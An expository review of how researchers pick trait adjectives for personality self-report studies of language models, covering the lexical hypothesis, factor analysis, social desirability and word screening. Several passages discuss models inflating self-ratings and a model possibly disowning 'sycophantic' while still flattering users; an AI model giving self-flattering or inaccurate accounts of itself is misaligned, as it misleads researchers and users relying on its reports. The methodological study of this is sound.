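# Choosing trait adjectives for self-report studies of language models

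## Trait adjectives, self-ratings and why the choice of words matters

In a self-report study of a language model, researchers ask the model to describe itself. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they write by predicting, piece by piece, how a text continues. One common design uses trait adjectives, which are words such as "patient" or "rude" that describe a lasting disposition. The researchers show the model one adjective at a time from a fixed list, called the adjective set, and ask for a number rating how well it fits. They then interpret the ratings together as a profile, such as "patient, fairly bold, hardly ever careless". Personality psychologists have long collected ratings from people in the same way, and most of the adjectives and statistical methods come from their work.

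In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 464 items each. Each item was bipolar, with two opposed descriptions, such as "orderly" and "chaotic", at the ends of one scale; a unipolar item shows a single adjective. They sent each item in a separate call so that no answer could influence the next, and the model replied with a whole number from 0 (entirely the left-hand word) to 100 (entirely the right-hand one). They then compared each model's answers with ratings that members of the public had given to 2,000 fictional characters. GPT-5.0's answers were close to the ratings for Data, the scrupulous android of *Star Trek*. The model's most pronounced traits included "intellectual" and "cooperative", and also "clean" and "on-time".

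It is hard to say what cleanliness would mean for a chatbot. But "clean" is a compliment, as is "cooperative", so a model that simply rated itself highly on every compliment would score high on both. Prama and colleagues themselves caution against reading self-ratings as neutral measurements of a model's character. Some of the problem comes from the models, but much of it comes from the list of words, which researchers can choose.

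### Why researchers use adjectives

The case for single words rests on the lexical hypothesis, which holds that differences between people that matter to other people end up as words. In *Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors*, Saucier and Goldberg (2001) reason that when speakers find a difference worth noticing, a word for it appears, and frequent use keeps that word in the language. A difference that matters a great deal should have many near-synonyms. If so, the dictionary is a rough inventory of the traits a community cares about, and a psychologist can start from it instead of from a private theory. John (2008) traces this approach from the German psychologist Klages in 1926 to the discovery of the Big Five, the best-known summary of personality: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect (or openness).

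The hypothesis also helps with sampling, because a language has a limited number of single words for personality. A researcher can list them, draw a sample from the list and say what the sample represents. Saucier and Goldberg point out that the number of questionnaire sentences a researcher could write is practically endless, so nobody can show that a given selection of them is fair.

This claim is about people, however. English speakers coined trait words for differences they noticed in one another, and chatbots may not differ in the same ways. Saucier and Goldberg also limit the claim to description, so that trait words describe how someone comes across without explaining why. This limit is useful for studying models, because a researcher can ask whether "patient" fits a chatbot's behavior without first deciding whether the chatbot has an inner life.

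The main alternative to trait adjectives is the full questionnaire statement. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models a 300-item inventory of statements like "I am the life of the party", each with a five-step scale from disagreement to agreement. Statements are concrete, which is usually an advantage, but many presuppose a human life. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) cites "I get chores done right away" as the kind of item that carries over directly to a model, although a chatbot has no chores. The adjective "orderly" avoids this problem because it is vaguer.

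Adjectives are also practical. They are short, and a few well-chosen ones cover much of the difference between the high and low ends of a trait. There are enough of them that a researcher can discard the unsuitable ones and still have plenty left. Many, including those on the published word lists, already have human trait ratings, in which people rate how well each word describes themselves, an acquaintance or a character. Questionnaires have human norms too, but usually for a fixed set of statements, and a researcher who rearranges the set loses the norms for the whole.

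A drawback of trait adjectives is that they are abstract. Saucier and Goldberg note that a bare adjective implies a sentence, so "courageous" on a rating form means "I am typically courageous". The respondent has to decide what "typically" covers. "Sociable" is much more general than "likes parties", and two respondents may have quite different behavior in mind when they give it the same rating.

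### The rating matrix and what researchers compute from it

Self-report data form a table, the rating matrix, with one row for each respondent and one column for each word. A respondent is whoever or whatever the row describes: a person, a fictional character, a model, or a model playing a persona. Suppose that four models rate themselves on three words from 1 to 7:

| | kind | patient | bold |
|---|---|---|---|
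| Model A | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Model B | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Model C | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Model D | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The correlation between two words is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely their columns rise and fall together across respondents. The calculation subtracts each column's mean (4 in all three columns here) from its ratings, multiplies the two deviations in each row and adds up the products. It then divides this sum by the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squared deviations. For "kind" and "patient", the four products are all 2 and add up to 8. The squared deviations add up to 10 in each column, so the correlation is 8/10, or 0.8. For "kind" and "bold", the products are 4, −2, 2 and −4, which add up to 0, so the correlation is 0.

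A principal component is a weighted sum of the columns, with weights of a fixed overall size chosen to spread the respondents as widely as possible. In the example, once all columns are rescaled to the same variance, the first component gives equal weight to "kind" and "patient" and none to "bold". It puts models A and B at one end and C and D at the other, and accounts for 60 percent of the total variance. A researcher might name it "gentleness", but the analysis does not supply that name.

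A factor is a similar idea, but here the researcher assumes that ratings on several words share a common source. Each rating is then a multiple of the respondent's position on that source, plus a remainder specific to the word. The multiplier is called the word's loading. With standardized ratings and a single factor, the correlation between two words equals the product of their loadings, so loadings of about 0.89 on both "kind" and "patient" would account for the correlation of 0.8. Saucier and Goldberg describe factors as ways of grouping variables, which is a more modest claim than saying that the common source is a thing inside the respondent.

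Both computations use only the columns the researcher included. If "daring" is added to the table above and each model gives it the same number as "bold", boldness becomes the first component, with 50 percent of the variance, and gentleness drops to second, with 45 percent. Adding the synonym changes what looks like the main difference between the four models, even though the models themselves are the same.

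The matrix also needs multiple rows, because correlations can't be calculated from one, and a single model that answers once supplies only one. Serapio-García and colleagues produced more rows by varying the text before each item. They combined 50 short biographies with different wordings of the instructions and collected 1,250 versions of the answers from each model. Prama and colleagues instead used correlations from the public's ratings of the 2,000 characters. Neither method is quite equivalent to testing a thousand human volunteers, because the variation comes partly from personas the researchers wrote in the first and from human judgements of invented people in the second.

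### Two meanings of social desirability

Psychologists use "social desirability" for two things, and the difference matters a good deal for building a list.

A trait word's desirability value is the average of judges' ratings of how good or bad it is to have the trait. "Generous" has a high value and "cruel" a low one, whether or not anybody has ever rated themselves on either. This is different from socially desirable responding, which is a respondent's tendency to give answers that make them look good.

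Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured both, though for questionnaire statements and not for adjectives. For the first, they had two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge on a nine-point scale how desirable each statement would be in an adult, and they checked the results against human norms. For the second, they had nine models answer the same questionnaire twice in the roles of 50 invented personas, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to make the best possible impression. The measure of socially desirable responding is the average shift between the two, divided by the standard deviation of the shifts. With ordinary agree–disagree scales the shifts were consistently large. (The measure has a blind spot. A model that already flatters itself under the honest instruction has less room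 to move, and may come out looking better than it should.)

A crude formula keeps the two meanings apart:

rating = true fit + (respondent's tendency × word's desirability value)

Desirability values here are positive for praise and negative for blame. If a respondent has no tendency to flatter itself, its ratings equal the true fit, even on highly desirable words. A respondent with a strong tendency rates itself higher on "generous" and lower on "cruel", in proportion to how good or bad the words are. We can't tell from a high rating on "generous" alone whether it comes from true fit or self-flattery.

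### How a list can produce its own finding

Suppose a researcher wants to know how energetic a model is. The adjective set contains two active words, "energetic" and "bold", and two quiet ones, "lazy" and "timid". The energy score is the average rating of the active words minus the average rating of the quiet ones, so it can range from −6 to 6. The model has no particular disposition toward being energetic or quiet, but it rates every compliment 6 and every insult 2. Its score is therefore 6 − 2 = 4, and the researcher reports that the model is energetic.

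The fault is that every favourable word on the list is also an active word. A better list fills all four cells:

| | Active | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | energetic, bold | calm, patient |
| Unfavourable | pushy, reckless | lazy, timid |

In the second study, the same model follows the same rule and rates both the active words and the quiet words 6, 6, 2 and 2. Both averages are 4, so the energy score is zero.

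In scoring their experiment, Okada and colleagues treat higher extraversion as desirable, in line with the usual view of the Big Five, so a respondent that tries to make a good impression will tend to come out as more outgoing too. Saucier and Goldberg found, across studies in many languages, that a researcher who extracts only one factor from trait words generally gets a contrast between good and bad qualities.

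That pattern can also make a check on data quality misleading. Prama and colleagues predicted each of a model's ratings from its other 463, using the correlations found among fictional characters, and then correlated the predictions with the actual ratings. The correlations were between 0.76 and 0.87 for the twelve models in their closed-source group and below 0.5 for all ten open-source models, with several near zero. Llama 4, for example, had described itself as kind and respectful but also traitorous. The low scores are good evidence of noise, but the high scores are harder to interpret because favourable traits tend to go together in human ratings, so a model that only praised itself would probably score well too.

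### The objection that self-ratings measure only habits of text

A more basic doubt is whether the numbers describe the model at all. Pikuliak (2024), in *On Using Self-Report Studies to Analyze Language Models*, argues that researchers too readily apply assumptions that hold for human test-takers. A model's answer to one wording of a question may not represent its behaviour elsewhere. The model may be unable to inspect itself and may have no consistent outlook to report. People who designed questionnaires for humans also had no reason to guard against respondents that answer at random or choose options for reasons unrelated to what the options mean.

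Two of Pikuliak's examples are directly relevant to word lists. The first is a stereotype test in which a language model fills a blank in a sentence about girls or boys with one of two words, and researchers treat its preference as a sign of bias. Pikuliak shows that roberta-base, a small model from 2019, tended to prefer the word that was more common in English (frequency and preference correlated at 0.39). Swapping girls and boys in the sentences hardly changed the preferences (the scores before and after correlated at 0.95), so they mostly reflected a preference between the two words rather than an opinion about girls. The second example is a study that compared an early Claude model's answers to opinion polls with those of people in many countries. Pikuliak re-examined it and found that a dummy model that gave every option equal probability matched the national answers slightly better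 on average than Claude did.

Pikuliak grants that self-reports can carry a meaningful signal, but he objects that researchers have no good way to separate it from the noise. His word-preference result comes from a model filling in blanks, so a chatbot that returns a number for "kind" may not have the same weakness.

Later evidence has not removed this doubt. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight open models rate passing states, such as how happy or focused they were, from 0 to 9. They compared the ratings with probes, which are directions in a model's internal activity that separate, say, its happy responses from its sad ones. Even where ratings and probes were reliably related, the probe reading taken before the question explained on average only 2 percent of the variance in the ratings, compared with 13.6 percent for the reading taken after it. In only 9 of 32 combinations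 of model and state did the rating follow the probe for its own state more closely than the other three probes. But when they pushed a model's activity along a probe's direction, the rating moved the expected way in 25 of the 32. The ratings therefore have some connection with the model's internal activity, but they are a poor measure of the particular state the question names. The study covered momentary states in models of at most 27 billion parameters, so its results apply to trait ratings of larger models only by analogy. On outward behavior, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that human raters rarely confirmed the models' descriptions of themselves.

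Pikuliak proposes better controls, and some of them have to be in the adjective set. A model that rates every adjective high, which psychologists call acquiescence, will rate both "tidy" and "messy" high. A model that praises itself will rate "tidy" high and "messy" low, as a truly tidy respondent would. "Bold" and "cautious" are both compliments, so the self-praising model will rate both high, and only a respondent that leans toward one will rate them differently. Without pairs like "bold" and "cautious", researchers can't distinguish self-praise from a disposition, however many models they test.

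## Collecting and screening candidate adjectives

English has far more words for describing people than any person could rate. In 1936 the psychologists Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert listed 17,953 of them, which later writers usually round to 18,000. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (Cutler and Condon, 2022), a draft that had not yet been peer reviewed, says that one sample of people can rate a few hundred words at most. A language model could rate all 17,953, but researchers need human ratings to compare its answers with, and those exist for much shorter lists.

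### From the dictionary to a hundred words

In 1967 Warren Norman excluded words for temporary states, social roles and looks, and kept about 2,800 words for lasting traits. Lewis Goldberg's 1982 list had 1,710 words. He dropped some words because they mainly expressed approval or disapproval. Cutler and Condon describe the 1,710 as the largest set that researchers have reported giving to people. The respondents were 187 American and 123 Australian undergraduates, which is a small sample for estimating correlations among so many words. The 1,710 words form almost 1.5 million pairs, and with 310 respondents some of those pairs would correlate at more than 0.25 by chance alone.

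In 1996, Saucier and Goldberg selected 435 words from larger collections, based on how familiar the words were to 25 raters, mainly undergraduates and law students. With the shorter list, they could use a larger sample of 507 self-ratings and 392 peer ratings.

Goldberg chose his 100 markers (1992) differently, looking for words that each belonged clearly to one of the Big Five factors. The markers are efficient for scoring someone on the Big Five. They are a poor choice for testing whether language models differ from one another along those five dimensions, because the selection has already removed many of the words that would have pointed to some other structure.

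Recent lists of trait adjectives can still be long. In 2022 Condon and colleagues published a set of 2,818 that researchers can select from.

Most of this cutting has rested on judgement. Cutler and Condon report that one or two researchers typically removed the words that seemed redundant, ambiguous, unfamiliar or irrelevant to personality. Critics have called the procedure subjective, and Cutler and Condon cite evidence that such decisions can change the resulting factors. But when they computed correlations from a language model's internal representations of the words, instead of from ratings, they got similar leading factors with 435, 1,710 and about 18,000 words. Neuroticism and openness appeared only weakly and inconsistently. So changing the word list probably affects the broadest contrasts less than the finer ones.

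### What each screen prevents

A Turkish list from 1999 shows how much the usual screens remove. Its compilers began with 2,200 adjectives that five native speakers had picked from three dictionaries. They took out most words for looks, social attitudes and special abilities, along with slang and purely evaluative words, which left 1,300. They then kept the 498 that students knew best.

Researchers screen adjectives for familiarity because people guess when they don't know a word. If a quarter of respondents guess at "taciturn", their answers add noise to its ratings and pull its correlations with other words toward zero. The screen still matters for language models, even though their training data probably contains "taciturn" thousands of times, because researchers have to compare the models' ratings with human ones.

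Ambiguous adjectives can mix two traits in one column of ratings. "Critical", for example, can mean fault-finding or analytically careful, and some respondents may rate one meaning while others rate the other. For one Greek list, seven students and graduates judged which of 3,302 adjectives were clear enough in meaning, and almost a third were removed.

Words such as "offended" describe temporary states, which depend on what has just happened. For a chatbot, that means whatever came earlier in the conversation, so its self-ratings on these words may reflect the prompt more than the model.

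Physical and social-status words describe a person's circumstances, even if those are fairly stable. If a list contains "wealthy", "married" and "elderly", the analysis may produce a factor for stage of life alongside one for kindness. A Chinese list excluded words for nationality, profession and appearance for the same reason.

Some words are of little use because nearly everyone rates them alike. A Hungarian team dropped 63 of its 624 words after collecting ratings, because the ratings for those words had extreme averages or little spread. Serapio-García and colleagues had a similar problem with one model. They had to remove two questionnaire items before they could compute reliability, because the model's answers to those items never varied and so could not be correlated with its other answers.

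### Words that only praise or blame

"Wonderful" and "evil" express approval and disapproval but don't describe what a person does. Removing such words changes the structure found in a later analysis.

Suppose that two unrelated things determine how a respondent is rated: how good an impression it makes overall (E) and how active it is (A), both with a variance of 1. Take one word for each combination of favourable or unfavourable and active or quiet:

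energetic = (E + A)/√2

calm = (E − A)/√2

pushy = (−E + A)/√2

lazy = (−E − A)/√2

Each of the four words has a variance of 1, half from E and half from A, so each dimension accounts for 2 of the 4 units of total variance. Adding "wonderful", which equals E, and "evil", which equals −E, raises E's share to 4 units out of 6, or 67 percent, and lowers A's to 33 percent, so the first principal component becomes a contrast between good and bad.

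Dropping the two words restores the tie, but E still accounts for half the variance, because "lazy" is an insult as well as a description. The screen therefore reduces the evaluative part of the data without removing it. No sharp line separates the words to drop from the words to keep. "Nice" has almost no descriptive content, "decent" has a little more, and "generous" has definite content, though it is just as much of a compliment.

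Dropping all such words makes it harder to measure how much a model praises itself, because "wonderful" tests this more directly than "energetic". A sensible compromise is to ask about a few of these words but leave them out of the factor analysis.

### Six properties of 876 German words

The screens assume that people can judge how familiar, lasting or flattering a word is. Leistner, Hommel and colleagues (2025) tested several such judgements in *Properties of Person Descriptors in the Natural German Language*. They first collected words from people rather than a dictionary, asking 187 participants to describe themselves and four others: a liked and a disliked person they knew well, and a liked and a disliked person they knew less well. The 4,369 descriptions contained 1,285 distinct expressions. The team excluded physical attributes, names of real people, words with no clear meaning, and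 nouns and verbs with no matching adjective, which left 876.

In the second stage, 456 other people each rated about 175 of the words on one property, from 0 to 100. Every word received about 15 ratings per property. To catch careless raters, the team mixed in invented words and excluded anyone who rated them instead of choosing "can't answer". Finally, the team gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the same instructions, ran it 15 times on each word, and averaged its answers.

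In the table, reliability is an estimate of how well the average ratings would agree with those of another group of raters of the same size, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Property | What raters judged | Reliability of human ratings | Correlation with desirability (human ratings) | Correlation of GPT-4o with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desirability | how positive the word is | 0.98 | – | 0.95 |
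| Stability | how lasting the trait is | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Observability | how easily others can see it | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Importance | how much it matters to know | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Base rate | how many people it fits | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Abstractness | how broad the word is | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Leistner and colleagues expected every reliability to exceed 0.80, but only the one for desirability did. They suspect that the online format or a more varied sample may have lowered the others. The wording of the question may also have contributed to the low reliability for abstractness. They point out that breadth across situations and persistence over time are hard to separate, so some raters may have judged breadth and others persistence.

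The correlations with desirability mean that a seemingly neutral screen can skew the list. Raters considered favourable words more lasting, so a researcher who keeps only the most lasting words will lose more insults than compliments. Keeping only words that fit many people has a similar effect. Importance had a correlation of 0.55 with the square of standardized desirability, so people tended to rate strong praise and strong blame as more important than milder words. Keeping only the most important words would therefore favour those that are hardest to separate from evaluation.

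The sampling method also affects how positive the list is. Respondents were asked to describe five people, three of whom were liked (counting the respondent), but 56 percent of the distinct words were negative. Only 4 of the 15 most common words were negative. People seem to reuse a few compliments and use a wider range of insults. A list of the most frequent words will therefore be more positive than a list of all the distinct words.

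GPT-4o's errors were systematic. Its base-rate ratings correlated slightly more with human ratings of desirability (0.70) than with human base-rate ratings (0.66), as if it treated desirable traits as common. Its abstractness ratings correlated more with human ratings of importance (0.41) than of abstractness (0.23). It gave its highest importance ratings to words such as "racist" and "violent", whereas people gave theirs to "honest", "respectful" and "reliable". It also sometimes interpreted words too literally, such as when it rated "unstable" as one of the least stable traits, though a person can be unstable for life.

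Repeating the question did not expose these errors, because GPT-4o gave nearly the same answer each time, whether or not people would agree with it. The reliability of its averages was at least 0.97 for every property, so high reliability does not show that a model's ratings match people's. Leistner and colleagues consider GPT-4o a workable substitute for human raters on desirability, though its ratings were more extreme than theirs, and advise caution on the other five properties. They add that human ratings need not be the best standard, since a model might capture some property better than a sample of people does. Testing that would require comparing how well each set of ratings predicts something else, such as how people judge one another.

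The raters were German speakers, mostly women and more educated than average, so the exact figures may not apply to an English list. The screening was also imperfect, since the final 876 adjectives still included "good-looking", as the team acknowledges, and "religious", which is closer to a group membership than to a disposition.

### Three lists used with language models

Researchers who study language models have mostly not collected their adjectives from a dictionary. Serapio-García and colleagues started from 70 bipolar adjectives that Goldberg had used to mark the Big Five in human ratings. They assigned these to the 30 narrower traits in their questionnaire, and where a trait had no suitable word, a psychometrician wrote one. The final list had 104 adjectives. They used these in prompts to make a model act more or less extraverted, anxious and so on, not as self-rating items.

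The 104 adjectives form 52 pairs, each with a low and a high word for one trait, but this balance is mostly formal. About half the pairs are a word and its negation, such as "kind" and "unkind", and most pairs contain one flattering word and one insulting word. A few, such as "predictable" and "spontaneous", are less one-sided. Negation also produces words like "unaltruistic" and "unaesthetic", which a familiarity screen might well have removed.

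In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used 144 traits in a task that avoids self-ratings. They told a model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and a second model judged from the reply which trait it had picked. The list is meant to give a broad picture of interaction styles, though they note that it is not comprehensive. It has no fixed pairs but includes some opposites, such as "verbose" and "concise". Only about a dozen words are plain insults, such as "arrogant", "foolish" and "credulous", and there are few moral terms, with "honest", "kind", "lazy" and "cruel" all missing. Several entries might not pass the traditional screens. "Satisficing" (settling for a good-enough option) is a technical term, "cool" and "critical" are ambiguous, and "historical" and "declarative" describe a text better than a character.

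Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, developed the longest of the three lists iteratively with Claude Sonnet 4. It has 240 traits with short descriptions. They wanted to find directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits, so they had a model write five pairs of instructions for each trait, with one instruction in each pair to show the trait and one to suppress it. The list includes everyday words of praise and blame, such as "generous" and "petty", as well as terms few people would use to describe someone they know, such as "structuralist" and "closure-seeking".

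| List | Size | Origin | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serapio-García and colleagues | 104 | Goldberg's markers, with additions by a psychometrician | 52 low–high pairs, mostly insult against compliment |
| Maiya and colleagues | 144 | a selection of interaction styles | unpaired; few plain insults |
| Lu and colleagues | 240 | written with Claude Sonnet 4 | praise and blame; instructions for and against each trait |

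Of the three sets, the 104 adjectives have the clearest basis in human ratings, though only the words from Goldberg have that basis. The 240 traits come with descriptions, which can clarify which meaning of an ambiguous word the researchers intend. But having a model propose the words risks circularity, because the model will probably suggest traits that often come up in text about assistants and characters, and it can easily miss a trait that nobody has yet written about in chatbots.

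Researchers can instead shorten a modern list by keeping only items with an established link to a human trait. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) does this with an instrument of 500 bipolar adjective pairs. It keeps a pair only if at least one of the two words exactly matches a word in Goldberg's published list of markers. This removes 92 percent of the pairs and leaves 40, with seven to nine for each of the Big Five.

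### Bodies, appointments and long answers

A word can pass all the human screens and still make little sense for a chatbot. "Athletic" implies a body, "punctual" implies appointments, and "thrifty", one of the 104 adjectives, implies money to save. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025), which uses Big Five adjective lists with language models, includes "punctual" among its words for high conscientiousness, next to "courtly" and "genteel". A model can still produce a number for each word, but the researcher can't know how it interpreted the word. It might read "punctual" as answering quickly, or give the rating that a conscientious person would give.

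Dropping these words is usually safest. Some can be replaced with a similar word that does apply. For example, "thorough" covers part of what "punctual" contributes to conscientiousness, and a chatbot can be thorough or not. A researcher might also keep two or three of the dropped words as unscored checks. If a model rates itself highly on "athletic", its high rating on "energetic" is less trustworthy. Leistner and colleagues gave their raters a "can't answer" option, which would also let a model decline a word that doesn't apply to it.

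Lists made for people may also lack words needed to describe chatbots. Long-winded writing matters little in most friendships, and none of the 104 adjectives quite means "verbose". "Talkative" comes closest, but a chatbot that never starts a conversation may still answer a yes-or-no question with three pages. "Agreeable" is too broad to pick out flattery and, unlike "sycophantic", is a compliment. The 144 traits include "verbose", "pedantic" and "sycophantic", so they cover common complaints about chatbots better.

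But a word can suit chatbots in general and still do little to distinguish one from another. In *Same Voice, Different Lab*, Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) ranked the same 144 traits for each of nine models of early 2026 by how often the model's replies expressed them when it had the choice. They avoided standard personality tests because they thought tests designed to tell people apart may measure something else in a model, or nothing at all. "Sycophantic" was among the bottom 15 traits for every model, whereas the rank of "poetic" had a standard deviation of 37 places across the nine. In a separate comparison of two OpenAI models, "poetic" fell from 29th for GPT-4o to 124th for GPT-5.1.

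"Poetic" would qualify for the list more easily than "sycophantic" under the Hungarian team's rule. But the low rank of "sycophantic" is hard to interpret, because the word is an insult, and a model may avoid it for that reason and still flatter its users. A list meant to detect flattery should also contain a milder word for similar conduct, such as "deferential".

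## Human ratings and similarity judgements as evidence of which words go together

It is hard to decide whether "deferential" and "sycophantic" name one trait or two by thinking about the words alone, but two kinds of human evidence can help. In trait ratings, two words go together if people who score high on one tend to score high on the other. In similarity judgements, people judge the words themselves by how alike they are in meaning.

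Raters often apply two words to the same people even when the words differ in meaning. Suppose raters call 20 out of 100 people "bookish", and call 12 of those 20 "shy" but only 16 of the other 80. The correlation between the two words is then about 0.36, yet few judges would say they mean nearly the same thing, because one is about reading and the other is about unease with people. Raters may also apply words with similar meanings to different people. "Thrifty" and "stingy" describe much the same conduct, but a rater is likely to call a friend thrifty and someone they dislike stingy.

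If a researcher drops "shy" because it correlates with "bookish" in human ratings, the study can no longer measure the two traits separately. This matters more for language models than for people, because a chatbot may combine traits that seldom occur together in humans. A study can only find that a chatbot is both bookish and bold if the adjective set has a word for each trait.

### Ratings of oneself and of others

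A total of 583 people used paper forms to rate themselves, a peer or both on the 435 trait adjectives that Saucier and Goldberg published in 1996. The scale ran from "extremely inaccurate" to "extremely accurate", with seven steps on some forms and eight on others. Some people also give more extreme answers than others, whatever the question. Cutler and Condon, who reanalysed the data, note that the ratings were already ipsatized, which usually means subtracting each rater's own average from their answers and dividing by the spread of those answers. This removes much of the effect of acquiescence. But if a list has more favourable words than unfavourable ones, it also removes part of the real difference in how well the favourable words describe people.

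People who rate themselves know their own thoughts and feelings best, but they may flatter themselves. Peers mainly see behaviour, and they usually describe people they like. Nearly everyone then gets a low rating on "cruel", so ratings on that word vary too little to correlate much with ratings on other words. Some researchers also ask people to rate strangers or people they dislike, to get more variation.

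Most correlations in such data are small. The average absolute correlation across all pairs of the 435 words was 0.086, and the first five components accounted for only 22.4 percent of the variance. Even with 899 sets of ratings, a correlation of 0.086 has a margin of error of about 0.065. A single correlation is therefore weak evidence that two words belong together, so researchers look for patterns across many words.

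### Comparing pairs and sorting piles

The most direct way to measure similarity in meaning is to have judges rate pairs of words on a numerical scale. But n words form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 words require 4,950 ratings and 435 words require 94,395. At five seconds a pair, one judge would need almost seven hours for the 100 words. Researchers can split the pairs among judges, but a judge's idea of "very similar" may depend on which pairs they rated.

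Sorting is much quicker. Each judge gets the words on cards and puts the ones that belong together in the same pile, with as many piles as they like. The similarity of two words is the share of judges who put them in the same pile, so every judge gives an answer on every pair. Suppose that four judges sort five words:

| | Piles |
|---|---|
| Judge 1 | kind, patient, calm / bold / rude |
| Judge 2 | kind, patient / calm / bold, rude |
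| Judge 3 | kind / patient, calm / bold / rude |
| Judge 4 | kind, rude / patient, calm / bold |

Three of the four judges put "patient" with "calm", so the similarity is 0.75. "Patient" and "kind" get 0.5. "Kind" and "rude" get 0.25, because Judge 4 made a pile for words about how a person treats others, and "bold" and "rude" also get 0.25. The method gives opposites the same score as loosely related words, so it is poor at finding near-antonyms unless the judges have instructions for sorting them.

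Sorting words into piles also loses detail. A judge can't say that "patient" is halfway between "kind" and "calm", so intermediate values come only from disagreements between judges. With 20 judges, a similarity of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.11. Judges who make large piles also have more influence. A judge who puts 20 words in one pile marks 190 pairs as alike, while a judge who splits them into four piles of five marks only 40.

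The instructions determine what a sorting task measures. Rosenberg, Nelson and Vivekananthan (1968), in *A Multidimensional Approach to the Structure of Personality Impressions*, had people sort 64 trait words into piles of traits that would occur in the same person. This records beliefs about which traits go together in people, so "bookish" and "shy" could well end up in one pile despite their different meanings. The researchers then used multidimensional scaling, which maps the words so that those often sorted together lie close to each other. (The other common next step is a clustering algorithm, which divides the words into groups.) Two directions explained much of the map. One ran from socially bad traits such as "cold" to socially good ones such as "warm", and the other from intellectually bad traits such as "foolish" to intellectually good ones such as "intelligent". The sorters therefore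 distinguished being good company from being capable.

### Judging how alike two people are

Similarity judgements can also be about people, and researchers can use these to study which traits matter most in an overall impression. Ratings alone don't show this, because a trait may vary a great deal between people and dominate the first principal component without mattering much to anyone forming an impression of them.

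In *Exploring the Representational Structure of Trait Knowledge Using Perceived Similarity Judgments*, Kim, Young and Anzellotti (2022) compared impressions of unfamiliar and famous people. Each unfamiliar person was described by one sentence about something they had done, such as volunteering at a soup kitchen or losing their temper at a barista. Of the 300 sentences, 120 were positive, 120 negative and 60 neutral. A group of 1,985 participants rated these people, each participant on one of 13 traits, including warmth, competence, dominance and the Big Five. Another 75 participants rated how similar pairs of these people were, from 0 to 100. The 300 people form 44,850 pairs, so the study used a random 900, with about five judges for each. For famous people, such as Amelia Earhart and George W. Bush, the researchers took existing ratings of 60 people and again used 900 pairs. They then tested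 how well the difference between two people on each trait predicted how dissimilar the judges found them.

Different traits best predicted similarity for famous and unfamiliar people, although the results for one group partly carried over to the other. Ratings of unfamiliar people were also more strongly correlated with one another, mostly because they followed how good or bad the act was. When Kim and colleagues removed this influence, a reliable structure with more than one dimension remained.

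The correlations between trait words therefore depend partly on how much the raters know about the person or chatbot they are rating. Someone who rates a chatbot after a single reply knows about as much as the participants who read one sentence about a stranger, and their ratings will probably show mainly whether they liked the reply. Researchers who want human ratings of chatbots should let people use each one for a while before rating it.

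### The ratings of 2,000 fictional characters

The character ratings that Prama and colleagues used as their standard come from an online quiz by the Open-Source Psychometrics Project. They cover 2,000 characters from 341 stories. They number over 72 million across 928,000 combinations of character and bipolar item, an average of about 78 per combination.

*Open-Source Psychometrics Statistical "Which Character" Personality Quiz*, an entry in the internet culture encyclopedia Know Your Meme, quotes the project's description of how it collected the data. Each volunteer rated 30 characters on one trait each, drawn at random from what was then a bank of 30 traits, and the project averaged the answers. A character's ratings on "shy" and "bookish" therefore come mostly from different people, and a rater who has just called a character bookish can't also call that character shy to be consistent.

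Dodds, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Archetypometrics, a Pragmateia*, used these data to look for basic types of character. They applied singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis. As *Archetypometrics of 'Friends'* (2026) explains, they interpreted and named only the first six dimensions:

- fool – hero
- angel – demon
- traditionalist – adventurer
- lone wolf – diva
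- outcast – sophisticate
- brute – geek

The dimension names are the researchers' shorthand. *Ousiometrics* (2021) lists the four pairs that best define "traditionalist – adventurer" as serious–playful, predictable–unpredictable, humorless–funny and uncreative–creative. Another researcher might have called that dimension "playfulness". The paper also reports that hero and villain lie at right angles, not at opposite ends of one dimension. The hero end has more to do with competence and purpose than with kindness, so a villain can be fairly heroic in this sense. Similarly, being capable and being good company were different directions in the 1968 map.

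Fictional characters have some advantages as rating targets. Thousands of people can rate the same character after seeing the same evidence, and nobody is rating themselves. The characters also range from murderers to saints, so the 464 items can include one about being genocidal, which would be useless in a survey of students.

But writers invent these characters, often from stock types. If "bookish" and "shy" correlate across the 2,000, that may be because screenwriters like shy bookworms. Fiction also exaggerates, which probably makes the correlations stronger than they would be among real people. The selection is also uneven, with 1,217 male and 782 female characters according to *Archetypes and gender in fiction* (2026). An earlier analysis ranked masculine–feminine seventh of 434 pairs for how well it described the differences between characters. Traits that writers give mostly to men,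 or mostly to women, will therefore tend to correlate even if they have little else in common.

Language models are trained on a lot of fiction, so the traits they associate with each other may be closer to this table than to one based on real people. This makes the characters a convenient standard for models. It also means a model could match the standard simply by reproducing the stereotypes.

### Do raters describe the person or the words?

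In the 1970s, Roy D'Andrade and Richard Shweder argued that ratings of people largely reflect raters' judgements of which words are similar in meaning. Psychologists call this the systematic distortion hypothesis. Nobody remembers everything an acquaintance has done, so a rater may be sure that Anna talks a lot but unsure whether she seeks out company. "Sociable" seems to go with "talkative", so the rater rates her as sociable too. If many raters do this, ratings on the two words will correlate because of what the words mean, whether or not talkative people are more sociable.

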